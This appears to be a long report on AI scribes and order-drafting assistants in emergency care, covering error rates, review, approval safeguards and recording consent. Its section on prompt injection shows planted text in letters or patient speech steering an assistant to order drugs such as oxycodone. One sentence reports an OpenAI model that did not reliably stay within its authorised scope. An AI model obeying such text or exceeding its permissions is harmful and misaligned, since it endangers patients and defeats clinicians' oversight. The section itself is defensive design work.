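It is uncertain how far any of this applies to notes. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) writes that automation bias is well documented for tools that recommend a decision, but that its effect on an AI-written account of a visit is an open empirical question. None of the six evaluations of AI scribes that Ekstrom examined measured effects on clinicians' reasoning. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations and reviewed them alone, so other evaluations may have measured these effects.

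### What editing shows

Most studies of how clinicians review AI drafts measure how much of the text they change. *Quality of Clinical Notes* reports the supplier's figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in Hawaii, clinicians said that, of the 494 notes they rated, 21.1% needed no edits and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

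Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited. Physicians in the first study had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so many of the 143 unedited notes may have needed no changes. But 5.3% of the assessed drafts contained an error that the physicians thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. At that rate, about eight of the 143 notes would have gone into the record with such an error. The number could be lower if physicians were good at recognising which drafts needed no changes.

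Heavy editing doesn't prove that a physician checked the note carefully either, since a physician can rewrite a paragraph to suit a personal style and leave the wrong dose in it. Melbourne's emergency physicians noticed many omissions, since they made the 722 additions described earlier, but that count excludes the ones they missed.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York gives a better hint of missed errors, because senior physicians also checked the text. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions and used AI to draft summaries of each hospital stay. Residents, who are physicians in training, edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, yet the senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the residents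 may also have edited less because the AI's prose was already polished, which can itself make errors easier to overlook.

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers would have to plant known errors in drafts and count those that remain after review. Raka and colleagues state that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors embedded in AI notes, and recommend planting errors in simulated visits.

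### A worked example

Suppose an AI scribe writes 1,000 drafts and 50 contain a consequential error. If clinicians catch 80% of these errors, 10 get into the record. If they catch 50%, 25 do. The 5% error rate is hypothetical, but it is close to the 5.3% of outpatient drafts with a potentially serious error.

Whether patients are better off also depends on how many consequential errors physicians make when they write alone.

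| Errors in 1,000 notes that physicians write alone | AI drafts, 80% of errors caught | AI drafts, 50% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No difference | 15 more errors |
| 20 | 10 fewer errors | 5 more errors |
| 40 | 30 fewer errors | 15 fewer errors |

The same scribe could therefore make records safer in one department and more dangerous in another. If physicians writing alone make 20 such errors, reviewers have to catch at least 60% of the scribe's errors to keep the records as safe as they would be without it.

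Some evidence suggests that the human figure isn't tiny. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of home nursing in which about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed never reached the EHR. Nurses left some out deliberately because they thought the problems were minor or outside their role. The commentary also cites randomised evidence that human scribes' notes were more than four times as likely to be rated accurate as physicians' own notes. Neither finding gives the number of dangerous errors in an emergency physician's own notes, which the comparison needs.

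A single catch rate also doesn't show which errors remain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes*, seven of the 23 potentially serious errors were omissions. At that proportion, the 50 errors in the example would include about 15 omissions and 35 other errors. If physicians catch 40% of the omissions and 80% of the rest, 16 errors remain, nine of them omissions. A tool that helped physicians catch every false statement would still leave those nine. The true share of omissions may be larger, because the physicians counted them from memory.

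### Nurses' accounts and the hospitals' case

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, describes what checking AI output can involve for nurses. It opens with the night shift of Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She tries to make sense of AI-generated summaries and orders for one patient, looks for errors, and suggests corrections. During the shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools, without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

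The evidence comes from a small and unusual group. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the researchers ran eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, a union that Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes as more hostile to AI at work than most US unions. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell how common these experiences are. Wells defends the method by arguing that little other independent research exists.

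Some nurses described output they couldn't correct at all. Luke (a pseudonym), a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, said that nobody at his hospital could change the shifts assigned by Timpani, HCA Healthcare's scheduling software. HCA replied that local nursing leaders can override the schedules when patients' needs require it, and that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the software's effect.

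A market-research survey suggests that the extra checking isn't confined to union members. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Fifty-five percent said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, and 63% said AI had added tasks without removing old ones. The questions covered many kinds of hospital AI, so the answers can't be attributed to scribes alone.

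Hospitals and developers argue that ambient AI saves nurses time and leaves them in control. *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion article in Fierce Healthcare from the US hospital group Advocate Health, says that more than 80% of nurses report meaningful time savings and that the nurse who gave the care reviews and edits every AI draft. Epic, the EHR company, also says that nurses edit each end-of-shift note before signing it. It reports an average saving of about one minute per note, and says that auditors at a Nebraska hospital found the notes clearer and more complete. TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* reports that nurses at the Miami Beach hospital helped design the process and practised describing their examinations aloud before using the tool with patients. That should mean fewer examination findings are left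 out.

The strongest claim from an emergency department, that AI reduces errors, comes from the US hospital group Mercy. Chief nurse Betty Jo Rocchio told HealthLeaders that AI summaries of emergency stays had helped to cut charting errors by about 60%, which is Mercy's own figure. AONL's *Mercy uses AI to save time, reduce documentation errors* explains that nurses no longer had to search separate records before passing information to the next team. Rocchio also described an unexpected fault in which some contents of the emergency physician's note didn't always reach the summary correctly until the physician signed the note. A nurse reading only the summary could easily miss this problem.

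Both sides may be right about different hospitals. A rule that every nurse must review every draft assigns the work, but it doesn't measure the result or give nurses time to do the review.

### What each remedy can detect

The first three remedies below work before the clinician signs the note, and the others help a hospital find errors afterwards.

| Remedy | False statement | Omission | Plausible but wrong suggestion |
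|---|---|---|---|
| Links from sentences to the recording | Yes, if the clinician follows the link | No | Only if it rests on a false fact |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Only where the software is unsure | No | Only where the software is unsure |
| Compulsory confirmation | Sometimes | Only items the form asks about | Sometimes |
| Random audits against the recording | Yes | Yes | If the auditor also judges the decision |
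| Incident reports | If somebody notices | Rarely | Often only after harm |
| Monitoring after software updates | A change in the error rate | A change, if the test looks for omissions | A change, if the test includes decisions |

*Beyond human ears* gives Amazon's HealthScribe as an example of software that links its notes to the transcript. A physician who doubts the line about surgery can open the linked passage and see that nobody discussed surgery. But the transcript can be wrong too. If the software dropped the "no" when Ruth said she had no arm pain, the linked passage would contain the same mistake, and only the audio would reveal it. Links also don't help with the missing blood thinner, because the note never mentions it. To catch omissions, the software could list medicines, allergies and symptoms that are in the transcript but not in the note.

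Following links also takes time. One minute of listening per note would use up most of the 73 seconds that Stanford's physicians saved. In the outpatient pilot reported in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians said that proofreading already offset the time saved.

Highlighting could direct that limited time to doubtful words, such as a drug name that sounded like another. But it can miss errors in text the software rates as certain, as when the models on intensive-care rounds filled in facts from context without marking them. Readers may also assume that unmarked text has been verified. Adding explanations to the software's output isn't a reliable solution, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

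The compulsory confirmation that Ontario's auditor general called for could range from a review statement like the one in Stanford's notes to a short form where the physician enters which blood thinner the patient takes, if any. The form is a stronger check because the physician has to recall the answer or ask Ruth. It could catch an omission, but only for the few items it covers, and physicians would soon start clicking through a long form.

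#### Checks after the note is signed

Random audits can find every type of error if the auditor has the recording, but they come too late to help the patient whose note was wrong. Small audits give only a rough estimate of the error rate: if an auditor finds five consequential errors in 100 notes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 2% to 11%. Staff may also resist the work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes*, entering an assessment took a median of 38 seconds, yet most physicians completed fewer than the 20 they had agreed to.

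Hospitals could use AI to check more notes, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. *One note in three* used two AI models to audit 565 notes from three commercial scribes, and the models had to try to refute each suspected error. Changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Even under the same strict instruction, one model flagged 54.8% of sampled notes and the other 27.8%.

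An AI checker, like a human reader, can miss what a note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that LLM checkers are poor at finding omissions. One checker's instructions help explain this. It was told to examine each thing in the note that was worded differently from the transcript, but a blood thinner missing from the note has no wording there to examine. A checker that first lists the important facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note would at least be checking for omissions.

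Incident reports are better at finding strange and rare failures, such as a note in the wrong patient's record, than at measuring how often errors occur. Somebody has to notice the error and be willing to report it. In the Black Book survey, 33% of nurses said AI had made them less willing to report a near miss, and only 38% felt safe overriding it. A low number of reports could therefore mean either that the software is safe or that staff are afraid to report errors.

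Suppliers change their software after hospitals have tested it. *Quality of Clinical Notes* recommends tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all. A sudden rise in unedited notes deserves attention, though it could mean either that the drafts got better or that physicians stopped reading them. Auditing ordinary notes to find out would be slow, because a hospital would need to check about 1,000 notes from each version of the software to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in consequential errors from 5% to 8%. The hospital could get an earlier warning by running both versions on the same test recordings and checking each note against a list of facts it should contain.

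### Losing the skill of writing

A clinician who seldom writes notes may become worse at checking them. Raka and colleagues describe three risks from an existing framework for teaching with AI. Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of use, never-skilling means failing to develop it, and mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors as if they were correct. Never-skilling matters most for omissions, because a trainee has to know what belongs in a note to notice when it is missing.

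Writing a note makes a physician decide what matters and explain why. Raka and colleagues cite evidence that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern that if an LLM lists the possible diagnoses, emergency trainees may get less practice at thinking of several causes, putting the dangerous ones first, and changing their minds as results arrive. However, much of that concern comes from viewpoint articles and surveys. No study cited in either paper shows that physicians who use AI scribes have lost these skills.

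Trainees have the most to gain from an AI scribe in the short term. In the study of five academic centres described earlier, residents who adopted one saved 94 minutes in the EHR per eight hours of scheduled time, according to Raka and colleagues, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all adopters. Training programmes therefore have a strong reason to introduce scribes, but medical schools have been slower to teach students how to check the output. Raka and colleagues checked public information from 25 leading US schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes.

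They recommend that trainees learn to write notes before editing AI drafts, and keep writing some without AI. They also propose simulated visits in which trainees correct a draft with planted errors, estimate how many they caught, and then see the actual number. An emergency department could give its experienced physicians the same test, with several open patients and a delay of a few hours, to find out whether its own catch rate is closer to 80% or 50%.

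## What safeguards does an assistant need before it may act?

Before an assistant acts on something it overheard, it has to establish which patient the words concerned, who said them, and whether the speaker meant them as an order. A clinician should also approve any action that could do serious harm, unless waiting for approval would do more harm. Several ambient products already prepare orders, letters and nursing entries from conversation. Where their developers describe the last step, a clinician performs it.

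### What current products prepare

In February, the EHR maker Oracle (2026) added order drafting to its scribe for US customers. The software listens to an appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and follow-up visits, which the physician reviews and approves. Oracle's announcement does not name any hospital that uses the feature. In March, Oracle (2026) extended its note drafting to emergency departments, but that announcement does not cover order drafting. The New Jersey hospital group AtlantiCare has note drafting in all of its emergency departments.

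Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which combines DAX Copilot with dictation software, leaves more of the work to the clinician. According to Microsoft's user guide, the software turns spoken instructions into plain text after the recording stops. The clinician then checks the text, copies it and pastes it where the order belongs. Microsoft also advertises that the software drafts referral letters and after-visit summaries, and Microsoft (2025) lists notifications to other clinicians among the features for nurses.

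Executives sometimes claim more for these features than their companies do. Abridge's chief executive spoke of placing prescriptions, but Abridge (2025) announced only that its scribe would queue up orders, starting in outpatient care. An Epic executive told TechTarget that the company's scribe was helping with "placing orders", whereas Epic describes it as suggesting them.

The versions for nurses fill in flowsheets, the grids that hold timed observations such as pulse and pain scores. HealthTech (2026) reports that Advocate Health gave Microsoft's version to about 130 nurses and nursing technicians at two sites and planned to add 450 nurses by summer 2026. Epic's version was live at 11 health systems in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical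 AI Agent to nurses* describes Oracle's version for nurses on hospital wards.

Other features are still plans or recent announcements. In June, *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Ambience was adding flowsheets to its product. Cleveland Clinic, which uses Ambience's scribe, says the two might work together on order generation. Epic's Agent Factory, a platform for building AI agents that act across the record system, has early users but won't be widely available until 2027.

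None of these developers describes an ambient product that completes a clinical order by itself. The usual rule is that AI can "prebuild orders, but a clinician must click 'accept'", as Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of the Colorado hospital group UCHealth, says in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Becker's article.

The nearest exception is Doctronic, a chatbot in Utah that responds to patients' requests to renew prescriptions rather than listening to a consultation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the chatbot sends renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor's review. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your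 prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt.

### One spoken sentence, two orders

Suppose Ruth's physician says at her bedside, "Let's get a troponin and hold the heparin." A colleague has already ordered heparin, a fast-acting blood thinner that hospitals give for some heart attacks. The physician wants to see the result of the troponin blood test before anyone gives Ruth the drug.

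The software first has to split the sentence into two proposals, a new blood test and a pause to an existing drug order. The troponin test can then go ahead while a question about the heparin is still open. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) uses a helpful format that gives each order a description, a type, an optional reason and the numbers of the transcript lines it came from. But the only types are medication, laboratory test, imaging and follow-up, with no separate type for pausing a drug. "Hold" is easy to misread because it means "don't give" in a hospital but can mean "keep" in ordinary English. If the software drops the word, it turns a pause into an order for heparin.

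Next, the assistant should check that it has the right patient, since the physician may have the wrong visit open on the phone. If the open record contains no heparin order to hold, the assistant should stop and ask. This check won't catch the mistake if the wrong patient is also due to have heparin, so the approval screen also needs to show the patient's full name, date of birth and bed.

The speaker must have the authority to give the order. Ruth's son might be a paramedic who would use the same words. Speaker labelling is sometimes wrong, and even a perfect match to a physician's voice doesn't show that the physician is responsible for Ruth. The login of the person who approves the order is better evidence. Authority also depends on the action. The department's rules may let a triage nurse order a troponin but not pause heparin.

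#### Decision or discussion?

A physician who says "Let's" may be giving an order or making a suggestion. The physician might add "if the tracing looks normal", or change the plan two minutes later after a call from the cardiologist. An assistant that acts on the first sentence will sometimes carry out a plan that the team has already dropped.

In tests, software that drafts medical orders from conversations misses some orders and adds false ones. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which six teams used software to try to extract 255 orders from 100 conversations, most of them mock or composed consultations. The main measure of whether the software found the right orders was a match score, which falls when it misses an order or adds a false one, and the best team scored 81.8 out of 100.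 If missed and added orders were equally common, that team's software would have missed about 46 of the 255 orders and added about 46 false ones. An order could count as a match even if its details were wrong. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025), from one of the competing teams, reports that the team's model had trouble extracting times and numbers, which are often the dangerous details to get wrong in a drug order.

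Newer models haven't removed the problem. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 70. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since the model reached only 76 even when given the correct list. More worryingly, when the researchers altered a fifth of each transcript, the score fell to 52 with passages deleted, 55 with details replaced by phrases like "same as last time", and 53 with the doctor using a patient's words, such as "run some bloodwork". Emergency physicians routinely talk to patients like this.

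Asking the clinician recovered most of the loss. After up to five short questions, the three scores rose to between 65 and 69. For Ruth, the software might ask, "Pause heparin now, or only if the troponin is normal?" However, Claude Opus 4.6 also played the clinician in this test, with access to the correct orders, so the test didn't account for real clinicians getting tired of answering. Questions didn't help when the transcript was complete. In separate tests on notes and billing codes, about 9% of questions made the output worse, often because the software rewrote something after an answer that contained no new information. An assistant that gets no clear answer about heparin should leave the order as it is.

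#### Conflicts, approval and the way back

The software then compares each proposal with the EHR. Another nurse may have drawn a troponin ten minutes ago, or the laboratory may need the repeat sample at a set time. The heparin may already be running, so someone would have to stop the pump as well as change the record. For a new drug, the software would also check allergies. Some of this information can't be obtained from conversation alone. Cohen and colleagues had an LLM trace the facts missing from draft notes of 3,000 US primary care visits. The LLM attributed a third of the missing facts to information held only in the EHR, such as doses and past history.

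The assistant can't rely on the EHR alone for Ruth, because it doesn't list the blood thinner she takes. If the assistant kept her remark from triage, it should show the remark beside the proposal to pause heparin, marked as unconfirmed. The remark doesn't conflict with pausing heparin, but it matters a great deal to anyone who considers starting the drug later. The proposal should also name who will decide again and when, because Ruth could miss a treatment she needs if her troponin comes back high and nobody remembers the heparin.

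Approval works only if the screen states the action plainly, as in "PAUSE heparin", and separates what the physician said from what the software filled in. Oracle's software completes orders partly from the patient's earlier orders and the physician's favourites, so it could fill in a familiar dose that nobody mentioned. Microsoft gives AI-written fields a blue background but removes it once the clinician edits the field. Correcting one word could make the rest of the field look checked. Because reviewers miss some errors, drug orders benefit from review by a second person. HLTH (2026) describes an Advocate Health agent that summarises patients' charts for hospital pharmacists, who still verify the medication orders.

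The last safeguard is a log that lets staff reverse the change. It should record the words the software relied on, the proposal as the physician saw it, any edits, the approver, the time, and the previous heparin order with its dose and rate. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025) states that the EHR can display the source of a filed flowsheet value, but that the nurse can open the transcript for only 48 hours. A hospital that found a wrong entry a week later would need another copy of the relevant line of the transcript.

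Reversing an order in the EHR doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Staff can cancel the troponin order without consequence until a nurse draws the blood. They can restart the heparin, but Ruth will still have gone hours without it.

### Choosing how much authority to give

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) draws the main safety boundary between software that suggests an action and software that carries it out, and notes that most academic hospitals wrote their AI rules for the first kind. A hospital should decide separately for each action whether an assistant may carry it out or only suggest it, because the same product may handle both letters and orders for blood thinners. The decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and how much time they have to check the action.

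Standing orders offer a middle course. A physician signs a rule in advance that lets nurses start certain tests or treatments for patients who meet written criteria.

| Action for Ruth | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time to check | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a referral letter | Little until someone sends it | Yes, before sending | Hours | Draft |
| Order a troponin | An extra blood test or a misleading result | Until a nurse draws the blood | Minutes | Act if a standing order covers her, otherwise prepare |
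| Pause heparin | A clot could grow | Partly, but the missed time is lost | Minutes | Prepare |
| Start heparin | Serious bleeding | Partly, as the effect takes hours to wear off unless she gets an antidote | Minutes | Prepare, with a second check |
| Call staff because she has collapsed | A wasted trip | Yes | Seconds | Warn at once |

The trade-off between speed and checking can also be put as a formula. Let q be the probability that a proposed action is right, D the harm from delaying a right action, W the harm from a wrong one, and r the share of wrong actions that the approver would catch. Acting immediately does less harm than waiting for approval when

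q × D > (1 − q) × r × W

The left side is the harm caused by waiting for approval when the assistant is right, and the right side is the harm that approval prevents when the assistant is wrong.

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and approvers catch 60% of its mistakes. On an invented scale, an unnecessary troponin test does 5 points of harm and delaying a necessary one does 1 point. On average, waiting for approval would cause 0.9 points of harm through delay and prevent 0.3 points by catching mistakes, so the assistant can order the test without waiting. Now suppose that wrongly pausing heparin does 500 points of harm and delaying a justified pause does 5. Waiting would cause 4.5 points of harm and prevent 30, so the assistant should wait for approval. It would have to be right more than 98% of the time before acting alone was better.

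The formula compares only acting alone with acting after approval, so it seems to favour acting alone when approvers click without reading and r is close to zero. In the heparin example, mistakes that get through approval still do an average of 20 points of harm per proposal (0.1 × 0.4 × 500). A hospital that can't make its checks more effective could keep the assistant away from heparin altogether.

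### When waiting is the danger

OpenCoreEMR, a medical-record software vendor, ranks AI agents from T0 (only retrieves information) to T4 (acts without human review), and considers T4 generally inappropriate in clinical settings. An emergency physician could reasonably object that waiting for approval also harms patients. If the only physician who can approve Ruth's troponin test is in the resuscitation room for forty minutes, the approval requirement delays the diagnosis of a possible heart attack.

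Medicine already relies on machines that act alone. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. Some public defibrillators also deliver the shock automatically, after a warning to stand clear, while others need a person to press the button. Without a shock or chest compressions, the chance of surviving such a rhythm falls by roughly 7% to 10% a minute, so requiring a cardiologist to approve each shock would kill people. Standing orders also avoid a wait for approval, and in many departments they would let staff give Ruth a heart tracing and a troponin test before any physician had seen her.

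These precedents support automatic action under narrow conditions. A defibrillator measures the heart's rhythm directly and chooses only whether to shock a patient who will probably die without it. A physician still approves a standing order, but once for the rule instead of for each patient, and a nurse checks that the patient fits. An assistant that infers an order from overheard speech acts on much less certain evidence and chooses among far more actions. If Ruth's recorded age and chest pain qualify her for a troponin test, software can order it without interpreting anyone's conversation.

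The objection is also weaker for spoken orders because the person who gave the order is usually still there. A physician can confirm an order to pause heparin in a couple of seconds if the confirmation request appears immediately. Products that show orders only after the recording ends cause much of the delay themselves. In a resuscitation, the nurse will act on the physician's words long before the software has processed them.

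The department should decide in advance what happens to a request when nobody is free to answer it. A troponin test could go ahead under the standing order. A question about heparin should go to another physician, and the assistant should never treat a lack of response as approval.

### Words an assistant should not obey

An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. In an emergency department, the misleading words might come from a television drama, a patient who tells the computer to order oxycodone, or a line in a scanned letter addressed to any AI that reads it. Critics of Utah's chatbot similarly worried that people with addictions might manipulate it to get medicines.

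Developers can instruct the model to ignore such text, but no instruction works every time, so the hospital also needs limits that the model can't change. Ruth's assistant might have permission to read her record and propose tests from a fixed list, but not to sign orders, open other patients' records or send data outside the hospital. If such text still misdirected the model, the assistant could propose the wrong test but couldn't order it or prescribe a drug.

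Confirmation should also be separate from the LLM. If the LLM writes the summary that the physician approves, the same planted text could make it describe a heparin order as saline. Ordinary software should build the approval screen directly from the order. The physician should confirm through a logged-in device, because a microphone could pick up a "yes" from the television.

Such limits matter even when nobody plants an instruction. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that an advanced OpenAI model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

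### When the network, microphone or record system fails

An assistant that loses part of its equipment should drop to a lower level of authority and make this obvious to staff.

If the network fails, the assistant should discard unsent orders or ask for approval again. If an order to pause the heparin arrives forty minutes late, it could cancel a newer decision to give the drug. The connection may also fail just after the assistant sends an order, so it can't confirm that the order arrived. If it sends the order again, Ruth could get two doses. Giving each order a unique number lets the EHR recognise and reject the second copy.

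A faulty microphone could cut the first word from "don't hold the heparin", so the software should never create an order from a sentence with a gap in it. It should ask the physician to repeat the sentence and show a clear signal if the audio stops.

When the EHR is down, the assistant can't check allergies or current orders, so it shouldn't prepare new orders. Staff normally switch to paper during an outage and enter their orders afterwards, so the assistant must not submit its own copies when the EHR comes back.

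Safeguards against charting errors can also delay urgent information, as Microsoft's guidance for nurse managers shows. When the software can't process a recording, the nurse sees a "Failure to Process" notice and gets no flowsheet, though the transcript may be available. Entries that the nurse hasn't filed are visible only to that nurse, for 48 hours. This keeps unchecked numbers out of the record, but if a nurse in a busy department is called away before filing, a dangerously low blood pressure could remain hidden from physicians.

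### Introducing the assistant in stages

A hospital can first test an assistant in simulation, where a wrong order can't reach a patient. Before UC San Diego let an AI system phone patients to prepare them for colonoscopies, it ran more than 500 test calls, analysed how the system might fail, and had nurses try to make it misbehave, according to Healthmonix, a healthcare analytics company. For an assistant that handles spoken orders, actors could say the heparin sentence as a question, retract it, say it beside the wrong bed, or say it while playing a patient's relative.

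In the silent trial that comes next, researchers compare the assistant's hidden proposals with what physicians ordered. Someone has to review the mismatches, because the physician may have forgotten an order. The trial also needs a plan for when the software detects a danger that staff have missed. In a silent trial in Kenya, a patient died after the software issued red alerts that were hidden from the clinical officer.

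A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to the proposals, so the hospital then needs a period of supervised use in which a clinician approves every order. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* calls for controlled studies of clinicians' behaviour using invented data, as well as large trials that track real decisions. OpenCoreEMR suggests measuring how often reviewers override proposals and how long they look at each one, since a physician who approves a heparin change in half a second probably hasn't read it.

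The length of this period should depend on the possible harm. If doctors review 250 orders and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2% (the standard upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of orders reviewed). That may be good enough for ordering a troponin test. A rate below 1 in 1,000 is a more suitable standard for heparin, and showing it would take about 3,000 orders without a serious mistake. A department that makes ten heparin changes a day would need 300 days. Agreement rates can also sound better than they are. Healthmonix reports that physicians agreed with 97% of Doctronic's recommendations in an early pilot, which means they disagreed with three in every hundred.

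A limited release then gives the assistant slightly more authority in one area, for a few predictable tasks. TechTarget reports that Mount Sinai in Miami Beach first used its nursing scribe on a single ward, for head-to-toe assessments, and planned to add pain and skin assessments later. An emergency department might start with troponin tests covered by its standing order, on weekdays, when the team running the project is present.

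#### Rules for stopping

The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes how one health system used clear go/no-go criteria as it expanded from one AI tool to 21. A hospital should apply similar criteria after launch and write them before seeing any results, because staff who have spent a year on a project will find reasons to excuse the first few errors.

Some events, such as an order for the wrong patient or one that bypassed approval, should stop the assistant after a single case. Others should stop it only after they reach a set number. Suppose a department pauses the assistant if three or more of its first 100 orders contain a consequential mistake. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of a pause is about 88%. If the true rate is 1%, which the department would accept, the chance is still about 8%. Raising the threshold to five mistakes would nearly eliminate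 these unnecessary pauses, but an assistant with a 5% error rate would then be paused only a little more than half the time.

The rule should also name someone on every shift who can withdraw the assistant's permissions immediately, without calling the supplier. Once permissions are withdrawn, staff should recheck any orders they have approved but not yet carried out. The assistant can keep drafting notes if the fault doesn't affect them, but it should go through another silent trial before it handles orders again.

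## Who must agree to being recorded, and where do the recordings go?

US federal law lets a physician record a conversation with a patient without the patient's agreement, because only one participant has to agree. More than a dozen states require everyone in the conversation to agree. The audio usually goes to the company that sells the AI scribe, which may keep it for days or weeks. Patients have brought four proposed class actions against hospital groups that use Abridge's scribe, claiming that they never gave proper consent. No court seems to have ruled in any of the four cases on whether a hospital broke the law.

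### From the microphone to deletion

A visit with a scribe produces an audio recording, a transcript and a note. The signed note goes into the hospital's EHR and stays there for years under state rules on medical records. The audio and transcript usually stay on the vendor's servers for a period set by its contract with the hospital.

Kaiser Permanente and Sharp HealthCare, two hospital groups that operate in California, both use Abridge. Kaiser says that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and that its data isn't used to train AI models (Los Angeles Times, *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI*, 2026). Sharp allegedly told one patient that his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). If both accounts are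 right, patients can't tell how long a recording will be kept just from knowing that a hospital uses Abridge.

It is harder to find out what the vendor may do with a recording in the meantime. Abridge says its research and development uses anonymised data that people have agreed to share, but the Dutch publication ICT&health found it unclear how far the company also trains its models on everyday visits. Audio is also difficult to anonymise, because the patient's voice remains after their name is deleted. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told American Community Media that contracts differ on whether a vendor may train models on recordings or share the data with other clients, and on what happens to the data when the contract ends.

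Patients who ask how their recordings are handled may not get a clear answer. Abridge's website refers them to their provider's privacy policy. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker and union representative, says Kaiser's managers told her committee that the technology was compliant but declined to show how.

#### Can a patient get the recording?

Gail Raphael asked a Washington state court for the DAX recording of a telehealth visit that ended with her physician withdrawing from her care. The trial judge ruled against her on 7 August 2026, according to Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. State law gives patients a right to their health information but exempts information that a provider compiles solely for administrative purposes. The judge decided that helping a physician write a note is one of those purposes, though this is only one trial court's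 interpretation of Washington law. The American Medical Association, which published Henry's article, had filed a brief supporting the clinic.

The judge's reasoning would fit less well if the assistant also gave warnings or prepared orders. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets patients see the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. If an assistant used Ruth's recorded remark about her blood thinner to stop the ibuprofen, the hospital would have used that remark in a decision about her treatment, and she would have a stronger claim to hear it. The transcript may also become the main record of the visit by default if a busy physician puts off finishing the note, according to the same guide.

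Early deletion protects patients from leaks, but it destroys the best evidence of what they said. Suppose Ruth reads her note three weeks after the visit and finds that it lists no blood thinner. If recordings are deleted after 14 days, neither she nor an auditor could check whether she had mentioned one. A hospital could keep a small random sample of recordings for longer, with those patients' agreement, and delete the rest quickly.

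### When one person's consent is enough

In a one-party state, a physician who agrees to the recording has normally met the requirement, even if the patient doesn't know about it. In an all-party state such as California, the patient must agree too, and so must any relative or interpreter who joins the conversation. Californians whose confidential conversations are recorded without consent can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm filed against two of the hospital groups discussed below, sets out these rules. HIPAA has no specific rule that hospitals must tell patients about AI scribes, even in one-party states, according to PYMNTS.

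#### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

A vendor can count as an eavesdropper even when the person using its product is entitled to record. US courts have often treated a recording tool as an extension of its user if the vendor only processes the conversation and returns it to the user. The vendor has a weaker case for this treatment if it also uses the conversation for its own purposes.

A federal court in California applied this distinction in August 2026 to Otter.ai, whose software joins and transcribes online meetings. The plaintiffs allege that Otter trains its models on the recordings. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that this alleged reuse led the judge to treat Otter as a third party and let most of the main claims continue. Otter also argued that federal law protected it because its purpose was commercial, but the judge answered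 that a company can seek a profit and commit a legal wrong at the same time.

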